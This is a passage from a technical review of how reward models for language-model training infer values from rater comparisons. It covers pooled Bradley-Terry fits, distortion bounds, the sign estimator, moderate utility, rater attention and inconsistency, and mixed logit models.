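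The result also depends on which answers the developer happens to compare. When answers 1 and 2 are equally common, the pooled fit ranks answer 2 first if answer 3 makes up 2% of the sampled answers, but ranks answer 1 first if answer 3 makes up 4%. More data of the same kind would not help. Shirali and colleagues looked for the same effect in 1,519 questions from Pew Research Center surveys, after inferring utilities for each political group from its answers. Some change in the mix of options altered the Borda ranking in 306 questions and the winner in 136. The pairwise choices were calculated from the inferred utilities, since the respondents never compared the options in pairs.

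Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that, even when raters' tastes differ, a pooled fit preserves the order of the averages if raters' deviations from the average utility are independent from one answer to the next and follow the same well-behaved distribution for every answer. Such disagreement acts like random error. Real disagreement is unlikely to meet the independence condition, because someone who dislikes one long answer probably dislikes others too.

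Siththaranjan and colleagues also trained reward models on human comparisons from Anthropic, in which raters judged helpfulness in half the data and harmlessness in the other half. They tested the models on prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer. The model trained on harmlessness alone scored the harmful answer higher in 3.7% of cases, the one trained on helpfulness alone in 52.4%, and the one trained on both in 25.1%. Pooling conflicting standards therefore affects which answers a reward model scores higher, but the raters' utilities are unknown, so we can't say how far the pooled scores are from the average utilities.

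### How much average utility a method can lose

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, calculate the worst-case cost of such errors. They define a method's distortion as the highest achievable average utility divided by the average utility that the method achieves, in the worst case. Utilities lie between 0 and 1, and every rater has the same consistency k. If each rater labels only one pair, no method can guarantee a distortion lower than

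D = (k/2) × (1 + e^(−k)) / (1 − e^(−k))

When no penalty holds the model near its starting point, the distortion of a pooled fit is at most D².

| Consistency k | Best possible guarantee, D | Upper limit for a pooled fit, D² |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.08 | 1.17 |
| 2 | 1.31 | 1.72 |
| 5 | 2.53 | 6.42 |
| 10 | 5.00 | 25.0 |

The worst case gets worse as raters become more consistent, because errors carry the information about strength of preference and consistent raters make few of them. Suppose k = 10 and about 4.8% of raters value answer a at 1 and every other answer at 0, while the remaining 95.2% value a at 0 and every other answer at 0.01. Every pair then splits evenly, so single labels don't distinguish a from the other answers, even though its average utility is 0.048, five times that of any other answer.

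A pooled fit can do much worse when training has to keep the model close to its starting point. Gölz and colleagues construct a case with three answers, in which raters mostly compare either a or b with a popular answer c that the starting model rarely gives. A tiny minority loves b, so b beats c slightly more often than a does, although a has a far higher average utility. The pooled fit therefore scores b above a. Training can't move the model far enough to make c likely, so it makes b more likely and a less likely. In such cases the distortion grows exponentially with k.

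Nash learning avoids this by not fitting a reward. Instead, it looks for a mixture of answers that wins at least half of all choices against any other mixture the developer allows. Gölz and colleagues prove that the method's distortion never exceeds D, even when training must stay close to the starting model.

These bounds concern the worst possible population, so they don't measure how much utility real populations lose. The ratio also depends on where the scale's zero is set. If we added 1 to every utility in the example with k = 10, answer a would be only 1.04 times as good as the others, while everyone's choices would stay the same. The example does show that single labels can lack the information needed to find the best answer, so any method guaranteed to find it needs an assumption about how tastes vary.

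### The sign estimator

Aouad and colleagues assume that taste differences are symmetric. For any pair of answers, let m be the average utility gap in favour of the first one, and let e be a rater's personal deviation from that average. Symmetry means that a deviation of +2 is as common as one of −2, and likewise for every other size. The share of choices that go to the first answer is

share = average over raters of 1 / (1 + exp(−(m + e)))

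If m = 0, a rater with deviation e chooses the first answer with some probability p, and a rater with deviation −e chooses it with probability 1 − p. Deviations are distributed symmetrically, so these raters balance out and the first answer's overall share of choices is exactly one half. Increasing m raises every rater's probability of choosing the first answer, so its share is above one half when m is positive and below one half when m is negative. Most choices therefore go to the answer with the higher average utility.

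Economists commonly model taste differences with the mixed logit model, which usually satisfies this assumption because it gives people's tastes a normal distribution. Two groups of equal size also satisfy it, so the majority choices in the three-answer example were all correct. The pooled fit failed there because no set of three rewards could match all three choice frequencies, and minimising cross-entropy produced a compromise between them that depended on the size of each mismatch.

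The sign estimator ignores the size of the mismatches. It replaces cross-entropy with a classification loss, choosing the reward function r that maximises

average of Y × sign(r₁ − r₂)

where Y is +1 if the rater chose the first answer and −1 otherwise. This is the proportion of labels that the reward model gets right minus the proportion it gets wrong. Given enough data on the three answers, the order 2, 1, 3 scores highest because it agrees with the majority on every pair. It keeps that advantage however often the developer samples each pair, so the method doesn't inherit the pooled fit's sensitivity to sampling.

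The loss is hard to minimise. A small change in the rewards usually leaves the order of every pair the same, so the gradient is zero and can't guide training, and finding the exact optimum is computationally intractable in general. Aouad and colleagues therefore replace the sign with a smooth S-shaped curve and make it steeper as training proceeds. Because the curve levels off, a single label can add only a limited amount to the loss, whereas under cross-entropy the penalty for a label that contradicts the model keeps growing with the reward gap.

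For weighted sums of features, Aouad and colleagues prove a convergence rate for the sign estimator. They measure its error by the angle between the estimated and true average weights, where 0 degrees means that every weight is in the right proportion and 90 degrees means that the two sets of weights are unrelated. With n comparisons, the angle shrinks in proportion to n^(−1/3), apart from logarithmic factors, so halving it takes eight times as many comparisons. A Bradley-Terry fit would need only four times as many if all its assumptions held. Earlier methods that allow equally general taste differences have rates of about n^(−1/d), where d is the number of features, so with ten features they would need about 1,000 times as many. The sign estimator's error shrinks faster than theirs because it does not estimate the whole distribution of tastes.

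*Theoretical Tensions in RLHF* (Xiao, Shi and colleagues, 2025) proposes a simpler change with a similar aim. When several raters label a pair, the developer replaces their labels with the majority vote and fits Bradley-Terry as usual. The fitted model ranks answers by how many others they beat, so it follows the majority choices when those choices are consistent with a single ranking. Xiao and colleagues argue that datasets with one label per pair already have this property, which would help explain why standard training works well. That argument treats a single rater's label as the majority view. In the 70/30 example, 47% of single labels would go against the majority, and a network that combines labels from similar pairs would recover the frequencies anyway.

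### A test on simulated people

Aouad and colleagues tested their method on 200 "digital twins", language models prompted with a real person's answers to about 500 survey questions. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, played each person and gave the probability that the person would prefer one chatbot answer to another, for 43,834 pairs of answers. From these probabilities, Aouad and colleagues estimated each twin's weights on 2,880 features of a text. They treated the average of the 200 sets of weights as the truth and checked how well each method recovered it from simulated choices.

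| Variance of the twins' tastes | Angular error, pooled fit | Angular error, sign estimator | Pairs in the wrong order, pooled fit | Pairs in the wrong order, sign estimator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As estimated | 63.2° | 41.6° | 11.6% | 8.2% |
| 4 times as large | 65.9° | 43.4° | 12.6% | 8.9% |
| 8 times as large | 70.9° | 47.1° | 15.4% | 10.0% |
| 12 times as large | 74.4° | 49.7° | 18.2% | 11.2% |

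The sign estimator did better at every level of disagreement, although nothing in the set-up made the twins' tastes symmetric. The share of wrongly ordered pairs fell from 11.6% to 8.2%, a 29% reduction, though the paper's text describes it as about 40%. The sign estimator also did better than a method that sorts raters into groups and fits a separate Bradley-Terry model to each group. That method improved on the pooled fit with two groups but got worse with three or five.

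It is less clear that taste differences explain the gain. Quadrupling their variance raised the pooled fit's angular error only from 63.2 to 65.9 degrees. The increase would probably have been larger if taste differences caused most of the original error. Some of the error may come from estimating 2,880 weights with limited data, which may affect the sign estimator less. A run in which all the twins had identical tastes would show how much of the gain remains without disagreement.

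The twins may also be a poor substitute for a diverse population. A single language model played all of them, and on a randomly chosen question, two twins' choice probabilities differed on average by only about 10 percentage points. The rows with larger variance partly address this, but they exaggerate existing disagreements without adding new kinds, such as strong opposition from a small group that an answer would seriously harm.

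### When disagreement is lopsided

Aouad and colleagues introduce the sign estimator with the 70/30 example, but the estimator gets it wrong. The new answer wins 52.6% of choices, so the classification loss favours it, as cross-entropy does, even though its average utility is −0.2. The symmetry assumption fails because most raters deviate from the average by +1.2 and the rest by −2.8.

No other method could solve this problem from anonymous single labels either. If everyone in a second population gained 0.104 from the new answer, they would also choose it 52.6% of the time. The two populations would produce identical data, but the average gain would be negative in the first and positive in the second. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that this problem is general when raters choose without error, and Shirali and colleagues extend the proof to any model in which choice probabilities vary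 continuously with utility.

Lopsided disagreement is common in the cases people worry about most. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises high-school students about college. Most of its users come from rich families and would slightly prefer not to read about Pell Grants, which are American aid for low-income students. For a poorer minority, the information could determine whether they can afford college. The disagreement would be symmetric only if some other group lost as much from the information as these students gain, which is hard to believe.

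The paper also needs to state the assumption more carefully. Aouad and colleagues assume symmetry for each answer separately, but the proof requires symmetry for the gap between two answers, which is a different condition. Suppose three equally large groups give answers A, B and C the following utilities.

| Group | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| 2 | −1 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | −1 | 1 |

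Every answer has an average value of 0, and raters' values are distributed symmetrically around it. But two-thirds of raters value A 1 more than B, while the others value it 2 less, so raters choose A over B 52.7% of the time. Likewise, B beats C and C beats A. If everyone valued B by 0.05 more, A would still beat B even though A's average would be lower. The results for weighted sums avoid this problem by assuming that the raters' weights are jointly symmetric, which makes the differences in value between answers symmetric too.

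If the gaps are symmetric, the majority choices follow the order of the averages, so they cannot form such a cycle. Cycles in the majority choices are therefore evidence against symmetry, and a developer with enough labels could look for them.

In *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026) examine how a reward model handles cycles. They split the model's cross-entropy loss above the lowest possible loss into two parts. The "embedding loss" arises because the model's features don't distinguish between some answers. The "agreement cost" arises because no set of scores can match all the pooled frequencies. Finer features reduce the embedding loss but tend to increase the agreement cost because they expose more cycles.

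In one example, three answers beat one another in a cycle, each winning two-thirds of the time. The log-odds around the cycle add up to 2.08, but the reward gaps around any cycle must add up to zero. If a coarse feature can't distinguish two of the answers, every frequency looks like one half, and the best reward model has an embedding loss of 0.057 per pair and no agreement cost. With finer features, the best model has no embedding loss and an agreement cost of 0.057, so the total is the same.

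Dong and colleagues found the predicted pattern in ratings of jokes, rankings of sushi and judgements of chatbot answers. The total loss was often lowest with an intermediate number of features, and they conclude that richer features can make a reward model worse. With unlimited data and a perfect fit, richer features could not do this, because a model with finer features can ignore the extra detail and give the same scores as the coarser model. The minimum at an intermediate number must therefore come from limits on how the rewards are fitted. A rising agreement cost doesn't prove that cycles exist, because pooling raters with different error scales also stops log-odds from adding up.

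### What the order leaves undecided

Even a perfectly recovered order may not be enough for training. Aouad and colleagues acknowledge that two reward models with the same order are sure to produce the same trained model only when there is no penalty for moving away from the starting model. With a penalty, they can guarantee only that the trained model gives better answers higher probabilities, provided the starting model already did so.

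Weighted sums of fixed features are an exception. Over a sufficiently varied set of answers, the order determines the ratios between the weights, and those ratios determine the spacing. Only the unit remains unknown, and a developer can account for it when setting the strength of the penalty. But developers usually train a reward model's features along with its weights. A flexible network could then stretch the top of its scale without changing the order of any pair or the classification loss, so the spacing would depend on details of training, such as how quickly the S-shaped curve steepens.

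The sign estimator also doesn't settle the trade-offs between prompts that Whitfill and Slocum emphasise. If raters only compare answers to the same prompt, it learns an order within each prompt but can't determine whether avoiding a medical error is worth more than improving the style of two poems. The method also sets every rater's error scale to one, so the average it aims at adds up utilities that are each measured in units of that rater's own errors.

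### Using information about who chose what

Shirali and colleagues keep average utility as the target and ask what a developer could do with more information about the raters. The least demanding option is to record when two labels come from the same person. From these records, a network can learn how likely one person is to make the same choice twice, which indicates how widely raters' utility gaps vary. The developer then adds a term for that variance to the predicted choice frequencies. In a small simulation with three groups, standard training favoured the answers the middle group liked best, while the corrected version favoured those with the highest average utility.

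The correction uses only the variance, so it can't detect lopsided disagreement. For the 70/30 example on its own, it raises the estimated gain from 0.10 to about 0.17, which is further from the true average of −0.2.

With a label from every group on every pair, a developer can recover the average exactly by keeping only the unanimous cases. Under Bradley-Terry, each group's odds of choosing the first answer are the exponential of its utility gap. The odds that all groups choose the first answer rather than all choosing the second are the product of these, so

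log-odds of a unanimous choice = sum of the groups' utility gaps

This works for the 70/30 example. In a panel of ten raters, seven gain 1 and three lose 3, so the sum is −2. Unanimous rejection of the new answer is therefore 7.4 times as common as unanimous approval, and the method correctly ranks the new answer lower. It also recovers the spacing as well as the order. But the ten raters would agree only about once in 10,000 attempts, and the developer would have to discard the labels from all the other attempts.

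Shirali and colleagues prove that, with more than three groups, this waste is unavoidable for any method that trains the language model directly on the labels and reliably finds the optimum. They tested the approach on chatbot answers with three simulated groups, who preferred long, short and medium-length texts. Using unanimous labels raised the reward model's agreement with the average utility to 93.9%, from 89.6% with a pooled fit. However, they redrew the labels for each pair until the three groups agreed, so the number of training pairs understates how many labels the better model used.

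A developer who knows which group each rater belongs to can avoid the waste by fitting a separate reward model to each group and averaging the scores. This uses every label and doesn't require symmetry, but each group needs enough data to fit its own reward model.

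## Does a person's error rate show how much a difference matters?

Anyone who infers values from choice frequencies assumes that people make fewer mistakes when the difference in value is larger. *Multinomial logit processes and preference discovery* (2020) offers the intuition that ranking two options should take less mental effort when a person prefers one more strongly. Supporters of direct measurement reply that some comparisons are easy for reasons unrelated to value, and that some important differences are hard to see.

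### Easy comparisons that matter little

Whitfill and Slocum describe two improvements that raters would prefer almost every time. One removes an obvious spelling mistake from an otherwise identical answer, and the other replaces dangerously wrong medical advice with accurate advice. Because raters would choose the two improvements equally often, a Bradley-Terry model assigns them the same value.

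One partial defense of choice frequencies is that samples of ordinary size are too small to distinguish between very large gaps. Frequencies of 99.9% and 99.99% correspond to gaps of 6.9 and 9.2, but they look alike in such a sample. Perhaps the medical gap is larger, and the raters haven't made enough choices to show it.

An older example is harder to answer because it adds a third option. Suppose a traveller is equally likely to choose a trip to Paris or a trip to Rome. If she had to choose between the Paris trip and the same trip plus one dollar, she would take the dollar almost every time, say 99%, which implies a utility gap of 4.6. Since Paris and Rome have equal utility, Bradley-Terry predicts that she would also choose Paris plus the dollar over Rome 99% of the time. But a dollar would hardly affect that choice. If it raised the frequency from 50% to 51%, the implied value of the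 dollar would be 0.04, less than a hundredth of the first estimate.

*Moderate Utility* (He and Natenzon, 2023) traces the argument to the economist Nicholas Georgescu-Roegen in 1958. In a version credited to L. J. Savage, a child can't decide between a bicycle and a pony. The shopkeeper brings out a second bicycle, identical except that it has a bell, and the child still can't decide between it and the pony. But the child immediately picks the bicycle with the bell over the one without. The bell is obvious because it is the only difference between the two bicycles, however little it is worth.

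Amos Tversky and Edward Russo tested this idea in 1969 with rectangles, whose true sizes they knew. They showed prison inmates in Michigan many pairs and asked which rectangle had the larger area. One rectangle was slightly larger than two others, which were equal in area. The inmates correctly picked it 85% of the time over the rectangle with a similar shape, but only 67% of the time over the one with a different shape. The log-odds are 1.73 and 0.71, so a Bradley-Terry model would estimate the first difference in area to be about 2.4 times the second, although the two differences were identical. Neither frequency is close to 100%, so the defender's partial answer doesn't apply.

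Differences in taste can produce a similar pattern even when all the comparisons are equally difficult. *Is Complexity the Problem?* (Si, 2026) shows this with an experiment on snacks. Participants chose KitKat over M&M's 84% of the time, M&M's over fruit snacks 58% of the time, and KitKat over fruit snacks only 61% of the time. KitKat and fruit snacks might be hard to compare. The same frequencies would also arise if nobody made mistakes and 58% of people ranked the three as KitKat, M&M's, fruit snacks, with the rest divided among three other orders. Si tested both explanations on this experiment and one about image similarity, and found that taste differences alone explained the data better than difficulty alone.

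Taste differences can't explain every such pattern. Suppose people choose a over b 90% of the time, b over c 90% of the time, and a over c 60% of the time. If nobody makes mistakes, at most 10% of people rank b above a and at most 10% rank c above b, so at least 80% must rank a above c. Si proves that even if people make mistakes, these frequencies are impossible unless some comparisons are harder than others.

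An experiment with lotteries also makes taste differences a less likely explanation. As He and Natenzon recount, Soltani, De Martino and Camerer adjusted a risky and a safe lottery for each of 21 students until the student was roughly indifferent between them. They then offered a third lottery that was better than the safe one in every respect. The students chose it over the safe lottery 95% of the time, but over the risky lottery only 78%. These rates correspond to gaps of 2.9 and 1.3, although each student valued the safe and risky lotteries about equally.

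### Dividing by the difficulty of the comparison

The moderate utility model, which Henry Halff proposed in 1976, repairs the formula by dividing each utility difference by a measure of how hard that pair is to compare:

P(a over b) = F((u(a) − u(b)) / d(a, b))

Here F is an increasing curve, such as the logistic, and d(a, b) is the distance between the two options. Similar options have a small d, so even a small difference in utility leads people to choose one much more often than the other. If d is the same for every pair and F is logistic, the formula reduces to Bradley-Terry. For the rectangles, if the areas differ by 1, d must be 0.58 for the similar shapes and 1.41 for the different ones.

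Thurstone's original law allowed for this by including the correlation between two specimens' fluctuations, which is probably higher when the specimens are similar. His Case V set that correlation to zero.

The distances must obey the triangle inequality, so the direct distance from a to c can't be longer than the distance through b. The model therefore predicts that if a person chooses a over b 60% of the time and b over c 80% of the time, they will choose a over c more than 60% of the time. Bradley-Terry predicts more than 80%. He and Natenzon prove that the weaker condition, called moderate transitivity, is their model's only testable implication. They cite a 1992 review that found frequent violations of Bradley-Terry's stronger condition but only a few of the weaker one.

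With this flexibility, choices no longer determine the spacing of the utilities. In their proof, He and Natenzon take any set of frequencies that satisfies moderate transitivity, give the options utilities of 1, 2, 3 and so on by rank, and then choose distances to fit the frequencies. A similar construction works for any other spacing that keeps the same order. The choices still determine the order of the utilities and some facts about the distances, such as that the two bicycles are closer to each other than the second bicycle is to the pony.

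Even the choice frequencies become harder to estimate. *Stochastically Transitive Models for Pairwise Comparisons* (2015) proves that under the stronger condition, the worst-case estimation error falls roughly as 1/n, where n is the number of options, but that moderate transitivity alone isn't enough for meaningful estimation.

An analyst who wants the spacing therefore needs information about difficulty from outside the choices, such as the options' attributes. Shubatt and Yang (2024), in *Tradeoffs and Comparison Complexity*, assume that a pair is easier to compare when the options are more similar feature by feature, and when one is closer to being better in every respect. Two flats that differ only in rent are easy to compare. If one is cheaper and the other is larger, a renter has to weigh money against space and is more likely to make a mistake, even if the overall difference in value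 is the same. Their measures of difficulty, calculated from the attributes, predicted errors, inconsistent choices and people's own uncertainty in experiments on three kinds of choice.

Researchers can also measure error rates using questions with a correct answer. In *Quantifying Lottery Choice Complexity*, Enke and Shubatt (2023) measured how often people failed to identify the lottery with the higher expected value, and built an index that predicts this error rate from features of the lotteries. They could then apply the index to problems in which people chose the lottery they wanted. A developer could similarly plant known mistakes in chatbot answers and record how often raters catch them.

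However, similarity doesn't always predict how hard two answers are to compare. Two long medical answers may be identical except that one recommends 50 milligrams of a drug and the other 5. They would be very close on most measures of distance between texts, so under moderate utility the better one should be easy to pick. But a rater who skims them may not notice the difference.

Similarity causes another problem when raters choose from more than two answers, because Luce's assumption fails for near-duplicates, as it does for the red and blue buses. *RLHF and IIA* (2023) gives the example of the one-word answers "dog", "cat" and "feline". If someone picks "dog" half the time and each word for a cat a quarter of the time, the standard formula for choices among several options puts "dog" ahead of "cat" by ln 2, or 0.69, even though the person would choose evenly between those two alone. Ziegler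 and colleagues' early reward model learned from choices among four texts, so near-duplicates could have distorted its scale.

### Important differences that raters miss

Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, models differences that raters overlook. The target is the value that a rater would assign to an answer after considering all the relevant information. For each pair, the log-odds of choosing the first answer are

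log-odds = η + β × (difference in considered value)

The attention multiplier β measures how strongly the difference in value affects the choice. It is large when the difference is easy to see and zero when the rater doesn't notice it. The default η covers influences unrelated to considered value, such as a habit of picking the answer on the left or the more confidently worded one.

Xing takes the form of this equation from the theory of rational inattention, in which people examine evidence only as far as the benefit justifies the effort. The theory multiplies differences in payoff by the inverse of the cost of information. Xing presents the theory as motivation for the equation, not as a derivation of it, so the equation needs its own evidence.

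In this model, an even split can mean that two answers are equally good or that raters missed a large difference between them. Suppose that correcting some medical advice is worth 5 but has a multiplier of only 0.02, because the mistake is buried in technical detail. The log-odds are 0.1, and raters choose the correct advice 52.5% of the time. If correcting a spelling mistake is worth 0.5 and has a multiplier of 8, the log-odds are 4, and raters choose the corrected version 98% of the time. A Bradley-Terry model would assign the spelling correction 40 times the value of the medical one, although it is worth a tenth as much. This error is worse than the one in Whitfill and Slocum's example, where the two improvements came out equal.

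Xing proves that no statistical method can separate value from attention using passive labels alone, meaning recorded choices without any other information about how the raters made them. For every pair, any values and any multipliers fit the data perfectly if the default is set to whatever remains of the observed log-odds.

For example, if raters choose one answer 88% of the time, the log-odds of that choice are about 2. This could be a difference in value of 1 with a multiplier of 2, or a difference of 10 with a multiplier of 0.2. It could even be a difference of 1 in favour of the *other* answer, with a multiplier of 1 and a default of 3. If we rule out defaults, the majority choices determine the order, but any spacing that keeps that order still fits the choices, even with more labels or a larger network.

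The proof lets every pair have its own multiplier and default. An analyst can again learn something about value by assuming that these are the same across many pairs or depend on recorded features. Bradley-Terry makes the strongest such assumption, that every pair has the same multiplier and no default. This assumption therefore needs support from something other than the labels, though the result doesn't prove that Bradley-Terry is wrong.

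Unequal attention can also reverse the order of the fitted rewards, even when most raters choose correctly on every pair. Xing's example has three answers, A, B and C, with considered values of 2, 1 and 0.

| Pair | Difference in considered value | Attention multiplier | Log-odds | Frequency of choosing the better answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 1 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 60% |
| A and C | 2 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 60% |
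| B and C | 1 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 88% |

If each pair is compared equally often, the Bradley-Terry fit gives A a reward of 0.98, B a reward of 1.11 and C a reward of 0. B gets a higher reward than A, even though A narrowly beats B, because B beats C decisively and A beats C only narrowly. These frequencies just fail moderate transitivity, but raising the frequency of A over C to 61% would satisfy it and still give B the highest reward.

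Xing also examined an existing experiment in which the true differences were known and eye tracking recorded the raters' attention. Twenty-five participants made 31,854 choices about which of two tilted bars was closer to a target angle. For pairs with the same true difference, each extra second spent looking at one bar rather than the other was associated with an increase of 0.91 in the log-odds of choosing that bar, nearly as much as for one full step in quality. This looks like a default, although people may also look longer at a bar because they are already inclined to choose it.

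### Answers without a stable preference

Both moderate utility and Xing's model assume that each rater has a value for every answer. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) question this in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*. They draw on decades of survey research in which people answered questions they had no opinion about, or formed an opinion on the spot from whatever the wording brought to mind.

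Ghafouri and colleagues looked for inconsistent ratings in two datasets with scores from 0 to 100. In PRISM, people rated chatbot responses, and in PluriHarms, they rated how harmful prompts were. The researchers used a language model to find pairs of similar items that the same person had rated, and called a pair inconsistent if the scores differed by at least 15 points.

| | PRISM | PluriHarms |
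|---|---|---|
| Similar pairs rated by the same person | 683 | 673 |
| Inconsistent pairs | 136 (19.9%) | 240 (35.7%) |
| Median rater's share of inconsistent pairs | 56.4% | 36.7% |
| Average difference in score | 23.7 | 16.3 |

The PRISM figures are hard to reconcile. If four-fifths of the pairs differ by less than 15 points, an average difference of 23.7 points requires the remaining fifth to differ by about 60 points or more on average. Yet among the 44 inconsistent pairs in which the person had rated exactly the same response from the same model twice, the average difference was 35 points.

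Ghafouri and colleagues sorted these 44 cases by hand. They classed 25 as "non-attitudes", where the person had no real preference. For example, one rater scored the response "Hi there! How can I help you today?" 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. They classed another 14 as preferences constructed on the spot. In one of these, a neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model got scores of 87 and 54, and the reply could seem either balanced or evasive. They attributed four cases to careless or confused rating and only one to a genuine but unsettled preference. Because the 44 cases were all inconsistent ones, these proportions don't show how common non-attitudes are in the whole dataset.

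In PluriHarms, 16.7% of ratings on pairs with equivalent meaning differed by more than 30 points. One rater gave a harm score of 100 to a request for steps to override a reactor's boron controls and 0 to a differently worded request for much the same thing.

Less consistent raters gave harm scores 13.2 points lower on average. Removing the most inconsistent raters changed the majority verdict on whether a prompt was harmful for 18.6% of prompts. Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that inconsistency is a bias towards permissiveness and not just noise. But a rater who scores nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent, so strict raters would look more consistent even if everyone's opinions were equally stable. Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has tested whether removing inconsistent raters improves a reward model.

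Raters who have no preference can distort a value scale, depending on how they choose. If they pick at random, they choose each answer 50% of the time and the fitted gap in value is zero, which is reasonable. If they follow the wording or order of the answers, the frequency moves away from 50% and the model learns a difference in value that doesn't exist. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that someone who chooses A over B in 75% of contexts may have a real but weak preference. They object that random utility models can't distinguish this person from someone with no preference who only reacts to the presentation.

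There is also evidence that people's moral preferences are more orderly than this suggests. *(Ir)rationality of Moral Judgment* tested 28 people's moral choices one person at a time, and all 28 fitted a model in which each person has a single consistent ranking but makes errors when choosing. The model fitted poorly when the researchers limited the error rates more tightly, so these people seem to have had a stable order of preference but made many errors. Because the model lets difficulty vary freely from pair to pair, its fit is evidence of the order of their preferences but not of the distances between them.

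### What intermediate options can measure

Defenders of choice frequencies can measure a large gap by adding up smaller ones, as in the construction based on Debreu's condition. In the medical example, a developer might write a series of answers, each slightly safer than the last, so that raters choose the safer of two neighbours about 73% of the time. If eight steps separate the dangerous answer from the accurate one, the gap is 8.

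The method requires comparisons to get harder as the steps get smaller. This was true of the tilted bars, where the log-odds of a correct choice rose roughly in proportion to the true difference in angle. But if we divide the traveller's dollar into 100 cents, she will still take each extra cent practically every time, so adding up the steps makes the dollar look 100 times more valuable than before. Other differences, such as a single spelling mistake, can't be divided into smaller steps.

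In such cases, it is better to compare both versions with the same third option, as we did with Rome. Under moderate utility, the triangle inequality ensures that two similar options are almost equally far from any third one, so both comparisons are nearly equally difficult. Suppose an answer beats a differently written rival 52% of the time when its spelling is correct and 49% of the time when it contains a mistake. The difference in log-odds is 0.12. If accurate medical advice beats its rival 60% of the time and the dangerous version wins only 5% of the time, the difference is 3.35, or 28 times as large. The choice frequencies then show that the medical correction matters more, as we would expect. The ratio of 28 is accurate only if the spelling and medical comparisons are equally difficult, which the developer would have to check or assume.

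Defenders can also test whether log-odds add up from pair to pair, as Bradley-Terry requires. In Xing's example, the log-odds from A to B and from B to C sum to 0.4 + 2.0 = 2.4, but comparing A and C directly gives 0.4, so the test would detect the problem.

Xing applied this test to votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare the answers of two language models. After Xing dropped ties and pairs of models with too few votes, 15,001 votes on 32 models remained. The best-fitting scores left 4.2% of the variation in the log-odds unexplained, compared with the 2.5% that sampling noise alone would produce on average (p = 0.008). The result weakened to p = 0.06 when Xing counted ties as half a win for each model. The misfit is real but small, since the best set of scores loses only about 0.003 bits of information per vote. But these votes combine many people and prompts, so differences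 in taste could explain the misfit, and a small average misfit could hide large ones on particular prompts.

A dataset can also pass the test and still give the wrong values. If every rater adds a bonus for concise answers, the log-odds still add up, but the reward model learns the bonus as part of those answers' value.

### Where each method works

Choice frequencies work well when the pairs differ in the same kind of way and are about equally hard to judge, as with the tilted bars. Drafts of one summary that vary in how much they leave out might meet these conditions. Frequencies are misleading when some differences are much easier to see than others, which is likely in a dataset that mixes spelling, style and medical accuracy.

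Direct measurement corrects only part of this problem. A rater asked what each correction is worth can state a small sum for the spelling mistake and a large one for the medical advice, even though both choices were easy. This is the main advantage of the payments that Whitfill and Slocum collected. Response times lack this advantage because both choices would probably be quick.

| Difference between the answers | Gap inferred from choice frequencies | Gap inferred from stated payments |
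|---|---|---|
| Obvious spelling mistake | Large | Small |
| Dangerous advice that raters recognise | Large | Large |
| Dangerous advice that raters don't recognise | Near zero | Near zero |

Neither method works for advice that raters don't recognise as dangerous, because a rater who hasn't noticed the danger won't pay to remove it. Xing argues that helping raters is valuable to the extent that it raises the attention multiplier on the comparisons that matter. For medical answers, that could mean hiring doctors as raters or pointing out the sentence where the two answers disagree.

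## Can differences in error be told apart from differences in values?

Suppose three raters have each made enough choices for an analyst to estimate how heavily they weigh accuracy and friendliness in a chatbot's answers. The estimated weights are 2 and 1 for rater A, 1 and 0.5 for rater B, and 1 and 2 for rater C. Each estimate is the rater's true weight divided by the rater's error scale.

A and B could have the same values, with B choosing twice as noisily. C must have different values from A, because no change in error scale can turn a ratio of 2 to 1 into a ratio of 1 to 2. But C may also choose more or less noisily than A. If A and C have the same error scale, accuracy and friendliness both have an average weight of 1.5. If C's error scale is twice A's, C's true weights are 2 and 4 in A's units, so friendliness has the higher average (2.5 against 2). If C's error scale is half of A's,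 accuracy has the higher average (1.25 against 1). A reward model that aims at average utility would therefore rank some answers differently depending on C's error scale relative to A's, which can't be inferred from the choices.

With enough choices from each rater, an analyst can recover the ratios between that rater's weights but not their overall size. Economists have argued for years about whether a better statistical model could recover more than that.

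### Letting weights vary between people

The mixed logit model gives each person their own weights, drawn from a distribution that describes the whole population. Each choice still has a Gumbel error. Since the analyst doesn't know anyone's weights, the model averages over all the weights a person might have:

P(a person's choices) = average over β of L₁(β) × L₂(β) × … × L_T(β)

Here β is one possible set of weights, and L₁ to L_T are the ordinary logit probabilities of the person's T choices given those weights. The average rarely has a closed form, so programs draw several hundred sets of weights at random and average the results.

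Mixed logit multiplies the probabilities of a person's T choices before averaging over people, because each person makes all T choices with the same weights. Suppose half the population picks the first of two answers 90% of the time and the other half picks it 10% of the time. A randomly chosen person picks the first answer with probability 0.5, just as if everyone picked it half the time. But the probability that this person picks it twice is 0.41, the average of 0.81 and 0.01, rather than 0.25. Mixed logit uses this gap in repeated choices to detect that people differ.

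*Correlation and Scale in Mixed Logit Models* (Hess and Train, 2017) cites a proof by McFadden and Train that a mixed logit can approximate any choice model as closely as the analyst likes. The approximation requires the right distribution of weights, which nobody knows in advance. Most analysts have assumed a normal distribution, and many have also assumed that a person's weight on one attribute is unrelated to their weight on another.

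### Adding a personal scale factor

Jordan Louviere and several co-authors argued that much of the apparent difference in people's tastes is really a difference in error. When they fitted a separate model to each person, the weights did not look normally distributed, and one person's weights often looked roughly like a multiple of another's. We would expect this pattern if people shared the same values but differed in consistency.

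Fiebig, Keane, Louviere and Wasi built a model to test this claim in *The Generalized Multinomial Logit Model*, published in 2010. Write b for the population's average weights, d for a person's deviation from them, and k for that person's consistency, which economists call the scale factor. The person's weights are then

k × b + γ × d + (1 − γ) × k × d

The number γ lies between 0 and 1 and determines whether consistency also multiplies the personal deviation. At γ = 0 the formula reduces to k × (b + d), so consistency multiplies everything. If k is 1 for everyone, the model is a mixed logit with normally distributed tastes. If d is 0 for everyone, people differ only in consistency, which is Louviere's claim in its purest form. In the model, k has a lognormal distribution, meaning that its logarithm is normally distributed, so k is always positive.

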